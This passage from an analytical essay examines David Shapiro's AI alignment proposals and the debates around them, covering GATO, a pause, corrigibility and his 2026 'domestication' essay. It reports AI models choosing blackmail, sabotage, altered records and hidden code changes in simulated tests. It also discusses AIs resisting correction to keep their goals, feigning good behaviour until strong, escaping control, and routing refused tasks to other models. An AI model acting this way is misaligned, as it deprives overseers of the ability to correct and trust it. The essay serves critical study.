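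Principles can also conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses a list of 3,307 values to build scenarios that force a model to trade one value off against another. The researchers linked the scenarios on which models disagreed most to problems in OpenAI's specification, even though that document is long and detailed. Shapiro's six words leave far more of these conflicts for the model to settle, so two models could both sincerely hold his goals and still act differently.

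New situations remain the hardest test. After the progress on blackmail, Anthropic published case studies from other simulated workplaces, in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Researchers could test Shapiro's goals in a similar way on a fairly small budget. Maiya and colleagues have released their code, so someone could write ten statements based on the three goals, train a small model on them and see what it does when honesty conflicts with its task.

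## Competing AIs, a pause and expertise: disputes from 2023 to 2026

Even if a developer managed to train one model to hold Shapiro's goals, that model would have to coexist with other developers' models. Shapiro expected AI to improve gradually, with many systems of similar ability competing. He hoped that the incentives studied in game theory, the mathematics of how agents act when their results depend on one another, would lead to a good outcome for people. If he was right, the wording of the goals would matter less, because other AIs could restrain one that had gone wrong.

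### Many AIs or only a few

Two people who had watched one of Shapiro's videos disputed this on LessWrong, in a discussion that seems to date from 2023. One thought he was ignoring the chance of a sudden jump in capability. If companies have built far more computing hardware than their software can use well, one software improvement could make a single AI much more capable within days, before any rival caught up.

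The other commenter, who works in AI strategy and governance, made the case without assuming a sudden jump. The number of AI systems in use is a poor guide to the number at the frontier. Training and running costs had kept rising, so fewer organisations could afford the best systems. The commenter expected one or a few AIs to end up as far ahead of the rest as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2, a gap so large that a thousand copies of GPT-2 would not restrain GPT-4.

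That is the stronger objection, though it depends on how long a lead lasts. A rival six months behind can still restrain the leader unless six months of progress makes a great difference.

The first commenter also doubted that a balance of power would protect people, arguing that if AIs fought, those willing to "burn everything else" for a simple goal would have an edge over those with more to protect, and humanity would probably become collateral damage. A kidnapper who cares about nobody has a similar advantage over a parent, and an AI with Shapiro's goals would be in the parent's position because it would have all life to protect. The podcast host Liron Shapira (not to be confused with David Shapiro) likewise claims in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity* (2026) that "even with aligned ASI [artificial superintelligence], the equilibrium is lethal". But ruthlessness is not always an advantage,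 because it costs an agent allies. An AI that others could trust might gather a large coalition against a ruthless one.

Game theory gives no general answer about which effect would be stronger. As the governance commenter pointed out, its predictions hold under particular rules and assumptions, and real people often play even simple games differently. A stable outcome also need not be good for those outside the game. For example, two supermarkets can settle into steady prices that suit them both but ruin the farmers who supply them. People would be in the farmers' position if AIs reached a stable arrangement in which human cooperation was worth nothing.

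Competition can also harm the people the AIs serve. If every boat on a lake has an agent that finds it as many fish as possible, each owner benefits until the lake is empty. An agent that worked for all the boats would have a reason to leave enough fish to breed.

### GATO as a plan for the world

Besides relying on competition between AIs, Shapiro proposed the GATO framework (Global Alignment Taxonomy Omnibus) in May 2023. Its seven layers start with individual models and extend to whole AI systems and regulation. In the video introducing it, he called it a roadmap that everyone on the planet could join at whatever level suited them. He also presented it as an alternative to a moratorium, because he thought nobody could stop the technology and it was better to "ride this wave".

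*Shapiro's GATO, a rare attempt at community action to Align AI* is a friendly critique by a blogger who has developed policy at local, national and international level. The blogger called GATO the best thought-through set of proposals they had come across, but thought the presentation became shakier as it moved past the first layer. They also doubted that governments could discuss, agree and enact such a plan in the time available, citing the repeated failure of the UN's climate conferences.

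The objection exposes a weakness in Shapiro's case against a moratorium. If governments are too slow and suspicious of one another to agree to a pause, they may also be too slow and suspicious to agree on how to align their AIs. Shapiro could answer that his plan requires less of them, because they could adopt the three goals without giving up their AIs, as a pause would require. That difference is real, but it disappears when the goals require an AI to refuse something its government wants.

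Shapiro has since used the framework in a way his critics might welcome, treating competition among AIs as a source of danger that somebody has to design against. He did so in a February 2026 post about Moltbook and swarms of AI agents, covered in Personal Learnings' *David Shapiro*, a collection of summaries of his newsletter. He divides GATO's alignment work into models, agents and networks, and argues that people who worry about one giant superintelligence overlook failures that arise between agents. For instance, if one model refuses a harmful task, an agent can send the task to another model. His remedies include reputation scores, strict limits on what each agent may access, and incentives under which no agent gains by misbehaving.

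### The dispute over a pause

In August 2024 Shapiro attacked the campaign to pause AI in a YouTube video, *Pausing AI is a spectacularly bad idea*. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, responded on 16 August with an episode called *David Shapiro Doesn't Get PauseAI*. Shapiro replied, and Shapira answered on 22 August in *David Shapiro Part II: Unaligned Superintelligence Is Totally Fine?* Neither episode was a live debate.

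In his description of the first episode, which My Podcast Data reproduces in *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, Shapira considers a plan reckless unless it pauses frontier development now, or at least prepares for a pause after a "warning shot" that enough people find terrifying. Three days after that episode, Shapiro published a post called *The Case for Accelerationism*. According to Personal Learnings, he argued that China would not stop building up its capacity and that America would not give up its lead.

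Shapiro's argument about China is a good one against a pause by one country, but PauseAI mainly seeks an international pause under a treaty that China also signs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the group saying this. To argue against that kind of pause, Shapiro would also have to argue that no such treaty is possible.

Whether a pause is possible depends partly on what each country thinks it would gain by racing. In an invented example, each country gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. But there is also a chance that any race ends with an AI nobody controls, in which case both countries get −10 instead.

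| Choice | No risk, other side pauses | No risk, other side races | 10% risk, other side pauses | 10% risk, other side races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 2.6 | −0.1 |

With no risk, racing is better whatever the other side does, so each country has a reason to cheat on a treaty. With a 10% risk, a country does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause (3 against 2.6), but still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. A treaty can then work, provided each side can check on the other. With these payoffs, pausing becomes the better response to a rival's pause once the risk passes one in fourteen, or about 7%.

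The dispute about China is therefore partly a dispute about alignment. People who think the winner of the race will control its AI see a reason to cheat on a pause, while those who think the winner will lose control see a reason for both countries to stop. Shapiro's later argument obscures this disagreement. According to Personal Learnings' summary, in February 2025 he derived a strategy of fast, transparent development from five axioms, one of which, that nobody can slow AI down, already rules out a pause.

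#### Who has to prove what

The first Doom Debates episode also dealt with the burden of proof, which Shapiro puts on those who predict catastrophe. According to Personal Learnings, he wrote in an April 2025 post that he had left the AI safety movement because he found thought experiments there but no hard data. Governments do not halt most new technologies, so he can reasonably ask why this one is different. Shapira, by contrast, calls doom the "default expectation" for anyone who understands basic things about intelligence, according to an episode description in My Podcast Data.

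Shapiro and his critics disagree about what to compare AI with. The record of earlier technologies supports Shapiro if AI resembles them, but it is much weaker evidence if AI is the first technology that can outwit its makers. His complaint about the lack of hard data is also weaker than it was in 2024, because models in Anthropic's tests have since chosen blackmail and sabotage in simulated workplaces. Those tests don't show that extinction is likely, but they are evidence of a kind that Shapiro said was missing.

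Shapiro's own estimate also makes it harder to put the whole burden of proof on the other side. On 21 August 2024, the day before the second episode, he published a calculation of the probability of doom. He multiplied the chances that superintelligence will come soon, act as an agent, escape control and be hostile. Polls of his audience gave 12.7%, and his own figures gave 1.9%. Both numbers are probably too low because they require hostility, and a machine could kill people for their resources without being hostile. Even 1.9% is about one chance in fifty, a higher risk than any regulator would accept when licensing an aircraft.

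#### What a pause would cost

Shapiro replies that delay also has victims. He argues for acceleration on moral grounds, because AI could relieve suffering and help avert climate tipping points. Suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, which is again an invented figure. A five-year pause would then lead to 50 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, so the pause would have to cut the risk by about 0.6 points to save as many lives as it loses. That is a third of the total risk on Shapiro's figure of 1.9%, and a twentieth on his audience's figure.

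The harm done by delay does not by itself settle whether to pause AI development, because much depends on whether a pause would make AI safer. It might not, since safety researchers would be limited to today's models and development might move to places with less oversight. Advocates of a pause would say that researchers need the time. The case for a pause would be much stronger if future generations were counted, since extinction would prevent them from existing.

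Shapiro and Shapira were closer on policy than the episode titles suggest. On 6 September 2024 Shapiro published *If, When, and How to Pause AI*, which, according to a summary by Personal Learnings, names events that would justify a pause, including a jump in unemployment caused by AI and the use of AI to design bioweapons. He proposed treaties with red lines and bodies to monitor them, modelled on the Outer Space Treaty. This is close to Shapira's fallback of preparing to stop after a warning shot. They still disagree about whether a warning will come while people can act on it. Shapiro has a reason to expect one because he believes progress will be gradual, but that reason does not hold for someone who fears a sudden jump, or an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

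### Correction and curiosity

The second episode was about corrigibility, which is whether an AI will let people correct it. An AI with almost any goal has some reason to resist correction. For example, an AI that wants to reduce suffering can expect to reduce it less if its owners give it another goal, so it has a reason to keep the one it has. Good values don't remove the problem, since an AI that was sincerely mistaken about suffering would resist for the same reason.

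Shapiro's plans make this worse. In *Benevolent by Design* he wanted a machine that would never give up its principles. He took a similar view in February 2025, when the Center for AI Safety reported that larger models develop coherent values that resist manipulation. The finding alarmed the researchers but encouraged Shapiro, because he expects models to become more coherent as they grow more intelligent, and coherence to lead them towards values that benefit everyone. He also proposed training models directly for coherence.

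The second step is doubtful. Coherent values are values that don't contradict one another, and a miser who wants only money has very coherent values. Two months later Shapiro wrote a novella about the danger, *Who Watches the Watchers?* According to Personal Learnings, it is about a benevolent superintelligence that slowly drifts from keeping humans alive to maximising coherence, and euthanises humanity after people stop auditing it. In the appendices he called such a drift more plausible than a sudden takeover but still unlikely, because there would be many different AIs, continued human scrutiny and failsafes. But failsafes are a means of correction, so his argument depends on the AI being corrigible.

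Shapiro has also accused critics of the nirvana fallacy, which is rejecting a workable plan because it is not perfect. The charge is fair against anyone who demands proof that an AI will never disobey. It has less force against people who ask only to be able to fix mistakes, since being able to repair an imperfect plan is usually what makes it tolerable.

If people can't correct a superintelligence, they need it to want them around. Shapiro's post *The Unspoken 0th Principle of Morality* (11 August 2024) argued that a curious machine would find a universe with humans more interesting than one without them. Personal Learnings describes this as a form of axiomatic alignment. In the GATO framework, that term meant a model's deep adherence to the three goals, but here the axiom is a value that people and machines might share without anyone imposing it. The argument now depends on advanced machines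 being curious whether or not they are trained on the right data.

Even if a curious machine found people interesting, they wouldn't necessarily be safe, because instrumental convergence applies to curiosity too. The machine would compare what it learns from people with what it could learn by using their resources for something else. It might find human history fascinating and still conclude that good records and a few thousand living people preserve most of what makes it interesting. Curiosity also tends to fade with familiarity, and a machine could come to understand people very well.

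People protect some things because they find them interesting, such as rare orchids and uncontacted tribes, but scientists have also killed many animals to find out how they work. Shapiro recognized this in 2021, when his worry about vivisection led him to pair curiosity with the goal of reducing suffering. That concern is still the best reply to his 2024 argument, because curiosity gives a machine a reason to study people, but the machine would need some other value to treat them well.

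### How much his background matters

Shapiro has no record as an academic alignment researcher. He managed very large corporate data systems as an engineer, according to organism.earth's *David Shapiro*. His YouTube channel grew quickly after ChatGPT's release.

The LessWrong critics did not hold this against Shapiro. The governance commenter, who planned to read his papers, thought he knew the literature "quite well" and had given a very good introduction to some of the known problems. The other commenter gave him similar credit. They complained that he was overconfident and imagined only how things could go right, a fault also found in people with doctorates.

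Credentials help people decide how far to trust claims they can't check. When Shapiro predicts that a certain kind of training will make a model identify with its goals, a record of successful experiments would be a reason to believe him, but he doesn't have much of one. His credentials don't affect whether an argument he lays out in full is sound, and anyone can check whether one of its axioms assumes the conclusion.

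Some of Shapiro's claims would need better evidence no matter who made them. In August 2024 he wrote that Anthropic had effectively solved alignment, citing a long conversation with Claude as evidence. Personal Learnings, whose summaries are mostly admiring, called the claim overstated. A model's statements about its own benevolence are weak evidence because it could make them whether or not they were true.

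Shapiro has also judged opponents by their motives. In September 2024 he compared people who warn of AI catastrophe with doomsday cults, point by point, and suggested that some were after status and money. Such motives may be a reason for suspicion, but the warnings could still be correct.

### Domestication: his position in 2026

By 2026 Shapiro had come to think that alignment was largely happening on its own. His essay *The "Domestication Hypothesis" of Artificial Intelligence* (23 February 2026) compares raw language models to the wolves that became dogs. He says nobody needs to design a safe AI, just as nobody designed the dog. In his account, training a model to be an assistant begins to tame it, and customers complete the taming by keeping models that are useful, cheap, fast and willing, and dropping models that lecture them or refuse.

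He concludes that the control problem will never arise. He expects thousands of generations of models before any superintelligence, each a little more capable and a little tamer than the last. No single AI could escape, he argues, because "thousands of competing lineages" check one another and serve buyers with different demands, from private individuals to armies.

The idea has some scholarly support. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on natural selection and advanced AI, argues that a ruthless market need not favour selfish machines, because people can select for docility and obedience. But it adds that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger to human societies if they "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

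Breeders can select only for what they notice. Pug breeders wanted flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Customers notice rudeness, delay and lost files, but they would find it hard to tell when an AI behaves well only because it is still too weak to gain by behaving badly. Shapiro also expects the best agents to work silently in the background, like a heating system, and to interrupt their owners only when they must. Such agents would be pleasant to use, but their owners would see even less of what they do. In 2024 he had counted the scientific community among the forces that would shape superintelligence. The essay's four groups of selectors don't include it, although scientists are the people most likely to look for hidden faults.

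Competing lineages of AI can still share the same flaw if they descend from the same model, a weakness in the claim that the LessWrong commenters might have predicted. Shapiro himself writes that developers can adapt one underlying model for all four groups of buyers, and that this pushes the leading companies to converge.

The essay also departs from his earlier views. In 2023 he rejected training on human feedback because people often want things that differ from what they need. Now he trusts "revealed preferences", meaning what people's purchases show they want. In July 2024 he thought the main danger was competition that pushes companies and nations to neglect safety. In the essay, he writes that competition between AIs "is not a problem to be managed". These views could both be true if customers reward safety and governments racing each other do not, but armies are also customers. He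 notes with approval that the market punishes models that refuse lawful military requests, whereas his original functions were supposed to make an AI disagree with destructive desires, such as acquiring weapons.

It is unclear whether Shapiro has given up the three goals. On 5 February 2026, eighteen days before the domestication essay, he published *What's the difference between a chatbot and an agent?* According to Personal Learnings, he argued there that most agents will never deal with a human and therefore need built-in values, for which he named the same three goals. The domestication essay says that humans will remain the main selectors and that nobody has to write a constitution. If the earlier post is right, most agents will work where no customer can see them, which is where domestication has the least effect and written goals would be needed most.
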